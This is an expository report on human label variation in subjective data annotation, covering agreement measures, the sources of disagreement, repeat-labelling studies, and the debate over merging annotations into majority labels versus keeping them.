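# Label variation in subjective annotation and the number of annotations needed per item

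## What is label variation, and how is it measured?

Label variation is the difference between the labels that people give to the same item. It occurs wherever researchers ask several people to judge a text, picture or video, whether to train or evaluate a machine-learning model. Suppose five people judge whether each of two images is harmful. All five call the first image harmful, but only three say the same of the second. The most common label is "harmful" for both images, so a dataset that keeps only that label doesn't show that the vote was unanimous for the first image and three to two for the second.

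| | Harmful – not harmful | Majority label | Label distribution | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous image | 5–0 | harmful | 1.0 and 0.0 | 0 bits |
| Split image | 3–2 | harmful | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.97 bits |

An item is one thing that people judge, such as a text, an image, a video, or a prompt together with the image a model made from it. An annotation is one person's judgement of one item, and that person is an annotator. Many papers call the judgement a "rating" or "response" and the person a "rater". The majority label is the label that annotators chose most often, which then serves as the correct answer in the dataset. With more than two options, it may have less than half the votes, so it is strictly a plurality label. The label distribution, which many papers call a soft label, is the share of annotators who chose each label.

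Entropy turns a label distribution into a single number. If p is the share of annotators who chose a given label, the entropy of the item is −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the labels. For the split image this is −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4), or 0.97 bits. Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and highest when all labels are equally common. The maximum is 1 bit for two labels and about 1.58 bits for three. When five people answer a yes-or-no question, entropy can only be 0, 0.72 (for a 4–1 split) or 0.97 (for a 3–2 split), so the split image has the highest entropy possible with five annotations.

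Disaggregated labels are the individual annotations, released unmerged and ideally with an anonymous identifier for each annotator. They contain more information than the label distribution. The distribution shows that two people in five did not find the image harmful, while disaggregated labels with identifiers also show whether the same two people dissented on the next fifty images. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026), a case study of how to test models that handle both images and text, treats soft labels and disaggregated labels as the two ways to preserve label variation.

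Four numbers describe the size of such a dataset: the number of items (N), the number of annotations per item (K), the number of different annotators in the whole dataset (R), and the number of label categories (M). *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) represents a dataset as an N × K table of responses, whereas the usual practice is to merge each item's responses into one label, which leaves a single column of N labels. One of its examples is a Stanford collection of social media comments with N = 107,620 and K = 5, rated on a scale from "not toxic" to "extremely toxic" with M = 5. The collection has 17,280 annotators (R), but only five of them rated each comment. Papers often don't distinguish R from K. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), a study of how machine-learning papers in social computing report their labelling,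 found that only a slim majority gave either number, with some giving the total number of annotators and others only the number per item.

How much variation to expect depends on the task. A task is subjective to the extent that people who understand the question and pay attention can still give different, defensible answers. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) places identifying who is speaking in a video near the objective end of the range, and deciding what the speaker intends near the subjective end.

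### Agreement, and how much of it is chance

The simplest summary of a whole dataset is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two annotators gave the same label. With more than two annotators, some may agree on an item while others do not, so the usual method is to count the pairs that agree. Five people form ten pairs. All ten pairs agree on the unanimous image, which gives 100% agreement. Four agree on the split image, three among the people who said "harmful" and one among those who did not, which gives 40%. The average over the two images is 70%.

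That figure is hard to interpret, because people who answered at random would also agree some of the time. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give two reasons why the amount of chance agreement differs between studies. The first is the number of categories. Two people who pick at random between two labels will agree on half the items, and with three labels they will agree on a third. The second is how common each label is. If 95% of items are in one category and 5% in another, and both annotators assign labels at random in those proportions, they will agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of items. An observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance. This matters for harm and toxicity data, where one label is often much more common than the other.

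Krippendorff's alpha is a measure of agreement that corrects for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it in terms of disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement observed among annotations of the same item, and D_e is the disagreement expected if the labels were unrelated to the items. Alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance. It can also fall below 0 because of sampling error or systematic disagreement. Krippendorff's smallest example has two annotators, Meg and Owen, and ten items. The labels are 0 and 1, where 1 could mean "harmful". The table counts the items that received each combination of labels.

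| | Owen chose 0 | Owen chose 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Meg chose 0 | 5 items | 3 items |
| Meg chose 1 | 1 item | 1 item |

Meg and Owen give the same label to six items and different labels to four, so D_o is 0.4. D_e is the probability that two labels drawn at random, without replacement, from all twenty labels are different. With fourteen 0s and six 1s, this is 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4 / 0.442, or 0.095. It is this low because their 60% agreement is barely higher than the 56% expected from random draws. They agree on only one "harmful" item, and the rest of their agreement is on the more common label.

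The same calculation works for any number of annotators and for tables with gaps, which is one reason it suits crowdsourced data, where different people see different items. Krippendorff's larger example has four annotators and twelve items, with 7 of the 48 cells empty. An item with a single annotation drops out because there is no second annotation to pair it with, so a dataset with K = 1 throughout contains no information about agreement. The formula can also count some mismatches as worse than others. If the five labels in that example are treated as unordered names, alpha is 0.743. If they are treated as evenly spaced points on a scale, so that confusing 1 with 2 counts less than confusing 1 with 4, alpha rises to 0.849, since most of the mismatches are between neighbouring values. Entropy ignores the distance between labels, so an even split between "not toxic" and "slightly toxic"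 has the same entropy as an even split between "not toxic" and "extremely toxic".

Alpha is one of several related coefficients, of which Cohen's kappa is the best known. They differ in how they estimate the agreement expected by chance. Artstein and Poesio give an example in which two people agree on 70 of 100 utterances, and they calculate 0.40, 0.34 and 0.35 for three of these coefficients. The differences are small, but they can put the same data above or below 0.67, a commonly accepted threshold for reliability.

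Alpha describes a whole dataset, so it can change even when the entropy of each item stays the same. For the two harm images together, D_o is 0.3 and D_e is 0.356, so alpha is 0.16. If the unanimous image is replaced with one that all five people call harmless, the entropies are still 0 and 0.97 bits, and pairwise agreement is still 70%. Alpha rises to 0.36 only because the labels are more evenly mixed and chance would produce more disagreement. A test set in which nearly everything is harmless can therefore have a lower alpha than a balanced set, even if people disagree no more about any one item. If every annotation is the same, D_e is 0 and alpha is undefined. Finding out which items people dispute requires the entropy or label distribution of each one.

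Neither number shows why annotators disagree. The two people who did not call the split image harmful may have clicked the wrong button, read the word "harmful" more narrowly, or seen the image accurately and judged it by other values, but the recorded vote is 3–2 in each case. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates what an annotator believes the right label to be from how reliably the annotator expresses that belief. Harvey and colleagues list five sources of disagreement, ranging from error to the annotator's identity.

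Similarly, high agreement does not show that labels are correct. Annotators who misread the instructions in the same way will agree with one another, and Artstein and Poesio make the same point about witnesses who share a prejudice. The survey *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) includes a photograph that is officially labelled "street" in an image dataset, but every annotator chose "inside city". The entropy is 0, and all the annotators are wrong by the official label, even though "inside city" is an acceptable answer.

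### The gold standard and the habit of three to five

Researchers call that official label a gold label, meaning the one answer per item that counts as correct. Uma and colleagues describe how gold labeling developed. One expert could label all of a small dataset. Larger projects hired several experts, collected two or three annotations per item, and had someone settle the differences in a step called adjudication. When that became too expensive, researchers turned to crowdsourcing, in which many people, usually without special training, are each paid a little to do a small part of the work. Most of these projects assumed that each item has one true label, which annotators identify with varying accuracy. Statistical methods for recovering the true label from noisy annotations date back to Dawid and Skene in 1979.

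Computational linguists began using agreement coefficients to check this process after Jean Carletta recommended one in 1996. The reasoning was that if trained annotators agree on a sample, they have understood the guidelines in the same way, so one person's label can stand in for anyone's. A typical project therefore had only one annotator label most examples. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) reported that this share was often more than 90%, and that more than one person labeled the rest only to measure agreement. They rejected the reasoning behind this practice, arguing that disagreement is often a sign that an example is vague or ambiguous.

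The habit of collecting three to five annotations per item has a different origin in Snow, O'Connor and colleagues' (2008) *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, which tested whether workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, could replace experts. Snow and colleagues collected ten annotations per item on five language tasks. In the most detailed experiment, workers rated 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall. Snow and colleagues averaged the ratings of one to ten workers and checked how many were needed for the average to correlate with the other experts' judgements as strongly as a single expert's ratings did. Pooled over the seven ratings, it took four workers. The number varied widely between ratings: two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, joy took seven and surprise nine, and for fear even ten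 workers fell short of one expert.

They also trained a simple emotion classifier on each kind of label. For five of the seven ratings, the classifier did better when trained on just one worker annotation per headline than on a single expert's labels. Worker labels cost only two dollars for 7,000, so the case for using them was strong.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, trace the usual 3–5 labels per item to Snow and colleagues' paper, and object that the number comes from work on machine learning in general rather than on evaluation. The objection is fair, though Snow and colleagues proposed no standard for test sets, and the older custom of two or three expert annotations probably helped make a small number look normal. Their experiment established how many non-experts it takes, on average, to match one expert when the experts' view is the target. It did not establish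 that four annotations are enough to estimate how a population divides over an image, or to decide which of two models is better. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, write that most researchers still settle for one to five raters per item.

### "Human label variation"

By the early 2020s, researchers in several fields had noticed that many of the differences between annotators were not errors, but each field described them in its own terms. Linguists wrote of "hard cases" or "inherent disagreement", computer-vision researchers of "human uncertainty", and human–computer interaction researchers of "contested labels". Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed "human label variation" as a single term for all of these and defined it as "plausible variation in annotation".

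The definition excludes mistakes such as slips of attention. Plank also preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that at most one label can be right, when often both are. In one of the paper's examples, someone asks whether everything is ok and the other person replies, "I'm just mad at my agent." Annotators have to decide whether the reply means yes or no, and either reading is reasonable. The photograph that fits both "street" and "inside a city" is a visual example. Plank urged researchers to release annotator-level labels, even if only for a small part of a dataset.

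Later authors have used the term in different ways. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, keep the narrow sense of legitimate disagreement as opposed to error. They describe how, over several decades, researchers first treated variation as noise to remove, then as a signal that could improve models. They argue that researchers should now preserve it as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*) because it reflects the plurality of human values. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), which studies whether a statement follows from a text or a picture, applies the term whenever several annotators give the same item different labels. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) puts "human" in brackets and does not class the variation in a dataset as signal or noise in advance.

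Reported entropy and alpha figures, when computed from raw annotations, measure label variation in the wide sense, which includes mistakes. Xu and colleagues concede that telling legitimate variation from error remains difficult in practice, and no formula applied to the labels alone can separate the two.

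## Why do people give the same item different labels?

The votes on an item don't show why people disagreed, but the reason matters because researchers usually want to remove mistakes, whereas differences of opinion may be what they set out to record. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement "noise" when it comes from mistakes or a flawed method, and "signal" when it comes from annotators' own beliefs and experiences.

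### Five sources of disagreement

Harvey and colleagues divide the causes more finely, into five sources of problems. They reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality, dating from 1972 to 2026, and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. The table gives their definitions and remedies, with an illustration of each source.

| Source | Definition | Illustration | Remedy |
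|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator did not follow the instructions | A tired annotator marks a hostile review as positive because it contains the word "great" | Retrain annotators, give them feedback or filter them |
| Ambiguity | The instructions do not settle the answer | Guidelines on harmful images don't mention news photographs of war | Improve the instructions or the label categories |
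| Impossibility | The item does not contain enough information | A photograph is too blurred to show whether an object is a gun | Reprocess the item or remove it |
| Subjectivity | The answer depends on values, beliefs, opinions or assumptions | Two people understand a joke in the same way, but only one finds it offensive | Improve the instructions or the label categories |
| Identity | The annotator is outside the intended population | A worker submits a chatbot's answer to a question about human preferences | Filter annotators |

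The source of disagreement matters because different sources need different remedies. According to research that Harvey and colleagues cite, managers of annotation projects often treat all low agreement as error, and reject large numbers of annotators without paying them. If the instructions or the items are at fault, new annotators will disagree just as much. Harvey and colleagues suggest letting annotators say that an item cannot be annotated, which helps to distinguish impossible items from unclear instructions.

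Errors can also come from the way a project is run. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) describes a sentiment-labelling project in which agreement fell from 92 to 60 over successive batches. Throughout the project, annotators confused "negative" with "neutral" most often, which suggests that these two labels are hard to tell apart. In the late batches, however, confusion rose between all pairs of labels. The paper attributes this rise to annotators labelling without much thought and working at different times, not to the texts.

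Subjectivity affects some tasks that sound factual, such as identifying a person's skin tone from a photograph. Better instructions remedy it only if the researcher wants a single answer. Identity differs from the other sources of variation because a reasonable answer may still come from the wrong kind of annotator. Groups can also differ in their average answers, so the choice of annotators affects the label distribution even when all of them are qualified.

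The study classifies the five sources but gives no figures for how common each one is. All ten interviewees worked in research and lived in North America, and only three had annotated images. Harvey and colleagues use "ambiguity" only for unclear instructions, but most other papers use it for items with more than one reading, as this report does below. An example in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* is "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where the talker could grammatically be the bird or the cage. That sentence would fall under "impossible" in Harvey and colleagues' scheme.

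### A model of one annotation

Measuring how much each cause contributes requires a model of how an annotation arises. For a numerical rating, the simplest version is

y = μ + δ + ε

Here μ is the shared reading of the item, the average rating that the whole population of annotators would give it. The stable deviation, δ, is how far one annotator's own view of the item is from the shared reading. The momentary noise, ε, changes each time the annotator answers, because of tiredness, distraction or a slip of the hand. Suppose the shared reading of an image is 3 on a five-point scale of harmfulness, and a strict annotator would normally rate it 4 (δ = 1). If the annotator is tired, misses a detail (ε = −1) and enters 3, the rating matches the shared reading only because δ and ε happen to cancel.

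*From Ground Truth to Measurement* takes this approach from psychological testing and survey research. It adds terms for the item's difficulty and the annotator's lasting tendency to misjudge. When the answer is a category rather than a number, the sum is an unobserved score that makes a given label more or less probable.

The stable deviation has two parts, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors named in the 2021 book *Noise*, using criminal sentencing as an example. Level noise is the difference between judges in average harshness. Pattern noise is a judge's departure from their own average in particular kinds of case, as when a harsh judge is relatively lenient towards white-collar criminals. The book also describes occasion noise, which corresponds to ε and covers changes within one judge, such as greater leniency on days with good weather. *A noise audit of human-labeled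 benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) applied these terms to the labels in AI test sets. Level and pattern noise include sincere differences of opinion, so "noise" here does not mean error.

The parts a researcher can estimate depend on who labelled which items. Subtracting one rating of an item from another cancels out the shared reading. If the two ratings came from different people, the squared difference averages 2(V_δ + V_ε), where V_δ is the variance of the stable deviations and V_ε is the variance of the momentary noise. If the same person gave both ratings, δ cancels out too, and the average is 2V_ε.

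Suppose the average squared difference between two ratings of an item is 2.0 when they come from different people and 0.8 when they come from the same person. The within-item variance is half of the first figure, or 1.0. Momentary noise accounts for 0.4 of it, and stable differences between people account for the other 0.6. If a thousand people each rated the item once, we could estimate the total variance precisely, but we couldn't tell how much of it was noise. For yes-or-no labels coded as 0 and 1, the averages are rates of disagreement, so the share of momentary noise is the rate at which people disagree with themselves divided by the rate at which they disagree with each other. The calculation assumes that people don't remember their earlier answers and haven't changed their minds.

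| Data | What a researcher can estimate |
|---|---|
| One annotation per item | Nothing about variation within items |
| Several people label each item once, without identifiers | The total variation within items |
| The same people label many items once each, with identifiers | How strict each person is on average; the rest of the variation stays merged |
| The same people label the same items twice | Momentary noise, and stable deviation by subtraction |
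| People also review their own labels | Which of their labels they stand behind |

In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) separated the sources of variation in more detail than most studies without repeat ratings. Eight AI systems summarised 290 Bangla sentences in emojis, and three fluent speakers rated all the summaries from 1 to 5. Their average ratings were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35, and such differences in strictness accounted for 29.1% of the variance that the study divided up. Another 22.9% came from individual speakers rating particular sentences high or low across all eight systems. Differences between the sentences themselves accounted for only 7.3%.

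That left a residual of 32.6%. Each speaker rated each summary once, so the residual combines momentary noise with stable opinions about particular summaries. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, notes the same limit in its design, which has one score for each combination of conditions.

Some measures also mix variation within items with variation between them. Kejriwal and colleagues first define pattern noise as the standard deviation of the items' average labels, but point out that this measure is 0.49 when everyone agrees that 60 of 100 sentences are plausible and 40 are not. They instead calculate the standard deviation of each item's labels, and then the standard deviation of those figures. The result is 0 when everyone agrees, but also when people split evenly on every item, so a low value does not necessarily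 mean that people agree.

### Asking the same person twice

Few researchers ask the same annotator to label an item more than once. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched the main archive of computational linguistics, which lists more than 80,000 papers, and found 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. They propose considering this consistency together with agreement between annotators, which gives four cases.

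| | Annotators agree with each other | Annotators disagree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| **Each is consistent over time** | Straightforward item, good data | Subjective item, different perspectives |
| **Each is inconsistent over time** | Systematic errors, or a change in people's values | Ambiguous or difficult item, or poor-quality work |

Sixteen crowdworkers labelled 200 items twice, two weeks apart. The items came from four English datasets, 50 from each, and had all produced high disagreement originally. The crowdworkers repeated their own label 74.2% of the time, while two different people agreed 66.7% of the time. Each crowdworker's consistency was between 67.5% and 81.5%, so a few careless people do not explain the result.

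Expressed as disagreement rates, these figures are 25.8% and 33.3%. Dividing the first by the second suggests that roughly three-quarters of the variation within these items was momentary. The share was about 81% for offensive language, which researchers usually regard as a matter of opinion, and 66% for textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. These are rough figures from a small group and from items that were already contentious. Even so, they are a reason not to treat every split vote on offensive language as a disagreement between settled views.

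The four cases remain unproven. Abercrombie and colleagues had two trained researchers mark the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and the two agreed poorly, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task. Even after they resolved their disagreements, the categories did not predict agreement or consistency. The scheme also puts ambiguous items and inattentive annotators in the same cell. Checking where the inconsistency falls may help separate them, since it probably comes from ambiguity if it is concentrated in certain items and from inattention if it is concentrated in certain annotators.

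Other repeat studies show that consistency depends heavily on the question. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026) reports that when one annotator relabelled 232 camera frames for visibility after three months, 54% of the exact labels changed. However, of the 161 frames that received a visibility class both times, 94% stayed within one class of the original.

People are also less consistent when their preferences are weak. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between pairs of AI answers and repeated their choices after three days. They were less consistent when they had called an answer "slightly better" than when they had called it "much better", and the researchers used only the stronger preferences to test models. Some judgements are quite stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of AI responses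 again after a substantial delay, with the order reversed, and their ratings moved by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale.

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored a set of texts for subjectivity a second time. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more strongly than either annotator's new scores correlated with their own old ones. This resembles the combination of high agreement and low consistency that Abercrombie and colleagues expected to be rare. But the two annotators' first scores were far apart for many of these texts. Scores that are extreme partly by chance tend to be less extreme on a second attempt, so momentary noise alone would produce some of the convergence.

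### Separating mistakes from legitimate variation

Asking an annotator to label the same item again won't reveal a mistake they make every time. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* illustrates this with two imaginary annotators, here called A and B, who each judge four remarks twice.

| Remark | A's labels | B's labels | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You're being ridiculous." | offensive, offensive | not, not | They have different standards and stand by them |
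| "Whatever you say, boss." | offensive, offensive | not, not | Both consider sarcasm offensive, but B keeps missing it |
| "Oh, that's just perfect." | offensive, not | not, offensive | The remark depends on context, and neither can settle on a reading |
| "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard." | not, not | offensive, not | Neither considers it offensive, but B slipped once |

"You're being ridiculous" and "Whatever you say, boss" have identical labels. The difference between the two cases appears only when B reviews the labels, stands by one and withdraws the other.

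*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset built around such reviews. Each of its 500 items has a premise and a hypothesis, and the task is to decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, false or neither. Four annotators chose one or more labels for each item and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, giving 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations for each item, including their own, without names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label, giving 7,732 judgements. A label counts as an error if none of the annotators who gave it endorsed their own explanation for it.

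In one item, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. The annotators chose all three labels between them. Only "neither" remained after the review, because the premise gives no upper limit on the price. The annotator who had chosen "false" withdrew that label, even though two of the other three accepted the explanation for it.

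| | Before review | After authors reviewed their own | After peers reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations rejected (of 1,933) | – | 11.4% | 17.2% |
| Labels removed (of 878) | – | 129 (14.7%) | 236 (26.9%) |
| Items affected (of 500) | – | 188 (37.6%) | 258 (51.6%) |
| Labels per item | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The 188 affected items outnumber the 129 erroneous labels, so they must include items where an annotator rejected one of their own explanations but another explanation still supported the label. By the annotators' own standards, about one label in seven was a mistake. The items still had an average of 1.5 labels each after these mistakes were removed, so much of the variation was legitimate. The error rate is not a good estimate for ordinary datasets, because these items came from a collection of cases on which earlier annotators had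 disagreed.

Self-review is an imperfect test of error. Annotators read other people's explanations before judging their own, so some of the "errors" may be changes of mind. Someone who has misunderstood the task will also keep approving their own wrong answers. Peer review catches more mistakes, but it can remove a valid reading that only one person sees.

Counting votes is an even weaker way to find errors. An earlier project had collected labels from 100 crowdworkers for each of these items. Weber-Genzel and colleagues took the 100 labels that those crowdworkers had chosen least often and found that only 35 were errors. The annotators who had given the other 65 still defended them. The 100 labels whose explanations the fewest peers accepted included 47 errors, and 100 labels picked at random would include about 15.

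*From Ground Truth to Measurement* reanalysed this dataset to see whether the disagreement came mainly from the items or the annotators. When "error" meant departing from the consensus, error rates varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale) than between annotators (0.30). The pattern reversed when "error" meant rejecting one's own earlier label, with 0.05 for items and 1.19 for annotators. The paper concludes that individual interpretations describe the task better than a single shared truth does.

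That conclusion is tentative. Four people are too few to estimate reliably how much annotators differ, and someone who often rejects their own labels may simply be careless or self-critical. Better evidence that annotators read items differently is that some pairs accepted each other's explanations more often than their general leniency would predict, although the paper concedes that shared habits or training could also cause this. The paper also reports that the odds of error were nine times higher on ambiguous items, but it used the labels themselves to identify those items. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* warns of a similar circularity, in which researchers infer from disagreement that a task is subjective and then use that subjectivity to explain the disagreement.

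### How instructions create or suppress variation

The amount of variation also depends on what annotators think they are supposed to do. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two approaches in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Descriptive annotation asks people for their own view, as an opinion survey does. Prescriptive annotation asks them to set their own view aside and apply the standard in the guidelines.

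They tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and the annotators labelled every post as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa, shown in the table, measures agreement among more than two annotators, corrected for chance.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel the post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
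| Prescriptive | Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

All three groups saw the same posts, so the low kappa in the descriptive group depends on the question as well as the posts. In terms of the model above, the detailed guidelines greatly reduced the stable deviations, but the short definition did not. The control group disagreed about much the same posts as the people who gave their personal opinion, which suggests that annotators use their own standards when the official one is vague. The experiment covers one set of guidelines and one topic, so the size of the effect may differ for others.

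The guidelines probably did not change anyone's opinion of the posts. The prescriptive group reported what a rule implied, so their near-unanimity does not show that the public would accept the rule. A social media company enforcing a content policy needs labels that follow the policy (Facebook's guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages in 2021), but someone who wants to know how users will react to a model's output needs the users' own judgements.

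Low agreement therefore calls for different responses in the two kinds of project. In a prescriptive project, it means that annotators misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap, and either is worth fixing. In a descriptive project, the disagreement may be the finding, and an agreement coefficient cannot measure quality. Röttger and colleagues object most to datasets that don't state which approach was used, because the labels then neither survey opinion properly nor apply a consistent rule. Harvey and colleagues recommend better instructions and categories as a remedy for subjectivity, which suits the prescriptive approach.

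Even detailed guidelines leave some variation. Röttger and colleagues note that extensive legal definitions of hate speech still leave room for interpretation, and that targeted instructions have reduced but not eliminated racial bias in hate-speech labels. Designers can raise agreement in ways that make the data less useful. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees worked on a team labelling trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, which could not agree whether to count an interrupted exchange once or three times. The team raised agreement by labelling longer stretches of text, but a remark that the jury heard three times then appeared in the data only once, and the interviewee thought the repetition mattered.

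## Should disagreement be merged into one label or kept?

Researchers with several annotations per item can merge them into one label by taking a majority vote, averaging, or asking an expert to decide, or they can keep the disagreement, which supporters call perspectivism. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) distinguishes a weak form of perspectivism, which only preserves the individual labels, from a strong form, which also uses them to train and evaluate models. Most objections to perspectivism apply only to the strong form, but the privacy objection applies to both.

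### The case against merging

One argument for keeping disagreement is that an item can have several valid answers. Aroyo and Welty asked people which medical relation a sentence expressed. One sentence stated that patients who received gadolinium agents showed signs of a disease. Some annotators answered that the agents caused the disease and others that it was a side effect, and Aroyo and Welty consider both readings reasonable. Guidelines can force annotators to choose one answer, but Aroyo and Welty think this only improves the agreement score. For example, one set of guidelines told annotators to treat geographic relations as static, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from the nation's capital counted as placing her in the capital.

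More annotations don't make this kind of disagreement disappear. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites a study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which disagreement about textual entailment persisted as they collected more ratings. According to Plank, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found plausible variation in at least 20% of their data.

*We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell and colleagues, 2021) applies the argument to test sets. Researchers who evaluate machine translation or image captions have long used metrics that allow several correct outputs, and Basile and colleagues want the same for classification. They reject proposals to remove disagreement from datasets or to test models only on items where annotators agree. Those changes might raise scores, but the scores would not show how a model handles difficult items.

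Another argument for keeping individual labels is that majority votes can repeatedly override the same people. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) calculated Cohen's kappa between each annotator's labels and the majority labels for the same items. Kappa was below 0.3 for 27 of 82 annotators labeling disgust and similarly low for more than 450 of 1,481 labeling sentiment. White annotators agreed with the majority sentiment labels more than Black annotators did, with average kappas of 0.42 and 0.37. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not statistically significant.

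These figures are only suggestive. Careless annotators also have low kappas, and the racial gap is small compared with the spread within each group (a standard deviation of about 0.26). But the method probably understates dissent, because each item had only three or four votes on average, including the annotator's own.

There is more direct evidence that some groups dissent consistently. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, describes a study of Twitter posts from vulnerable communities in Chicago. Members of those communities labelled more posts as aggressive than student annotators did. In a pool made up mostly of students, a majority vote would usually record the students' view.

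An annotator who disagrees with the majority isn't necessarily wrong. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that researchers confuse statistical bias with prejudice. An annotator whose labels are far from the average is statistically biased, but if that annotator knows more about the community in question, the average may be the prejudiced answer.

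Finally, users of a dataset cannot recover the individual votes from a majority label. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore urge developers to release the votes and let users decide how to combine them.

### The case for one label

Some questions have a right answer, and Plank accepts that assuming a single truth makes sense when people largely agree, as on whether an image contains a bird. If annotators make mistakes independently, merging their labels removes many of those mistakes. For example, when five such annotators are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 94% of the time. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) calls majority voting a strong baseline even against more complex methods, but notes that it assumes equally reliable annotators and random errors. Majority voting does not help when most annotators misread an item in the same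 way.

An expert may then be a better source for the single label. Fleisig and colleagues say it would be unreasonable to give people without medical training a task that requires medical knowledge. Aroyo and Welty are more sceptical of experts, who often marked a medical relation because they knew it to be true, even though the sentence didn't express it. But they also report accuracy of 81% for the crowd and 79% for the experts, and measuring accuracy requires some standard of correctness.

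In prescriptive annotation, a written policy already defines the right label. Even without one, someone often has to make a decision. A filter must either block or allow an image, however divided people are. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study how to check AI systems that replace human raters. They express such decisions as a cutoff, where an item counts as toxic if at least a share τ of people would call it toxic. An image that three people in five consider harmful is blocked at τ = 0.5 and allowed at τ = 0.7. Guerdan and colleagues treat the cutoff as a policy decision, which is a reason to keep the individual votes and merge them only when the decision is made.

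The cutoff also need not be one half. Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues (*The 4th Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP*, 2025) report new annotations for 1,983 online comments and found that merged labels giving more weight to minority votes for "toxic" led models to miss fewer toxic comments. A developer who worries more about missed harm than false alarms might prefer such a rule.

A more serious objection is that kept disagreement may consist of error or prejudice. About one label in seven in VariErr NLI was a mistake by the standards of the annotator who gave it, and *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) warns that some variation comes from misinterpretation. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) adds that methods for learning from disagreement usually assume that the label categories are adequate. If the criteria are vague, researchers may keep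 disagreement caused by a flawed questionnaire as though it reflected different perspectives.

A prejudiced annotator may sincerely find a racist joke harmless. *What Does Perspectivism Mean?* (Valette, 2024) argues that perspectivists mistake sincerity for truth, since a sincere label is evidence about the annotator rather than the text. Valette also objects that recording group differences makes discrimination measurable without fighting it. A perspectivist can reply that a majority vote also preserves prejudice when most annotators share it, and that people who have only the merged labels are less likely to notice.

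Valette's complaint about working conditions is harder to answer. Annotation remains tedious and badly paid, and tiring work can produce variation. Working conditions can also keep annotators from recording disagreement, and releasing every vote does not recover it. Munir and colleagues report that annotators often avoid subjective answers because clients may refuse to pay for work that departs from the instructions.

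### What perspectivists leave undecided

Fleisig and colleagues sympathise with perspectivism but argue that its supporters often leave important assumptions unstated, such as whose views should count and whether all views should count equally. A label distribution gives equal weight to each person who happened to take part, so it is less neutral than it may look. Fleisig and colleagues describe a range from "democratic" tasks, such as setting a community's norms, to "expert-driven" ones, and ask researchers to state where their task belongs.

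Researchers also rarely say which disagreements are acceptable. One could reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". Labels for hate speech have no such obvious limit. If researchers don't set a limit, it depends on whom they recruited, and people who think it unfair will find it hard to challenge.

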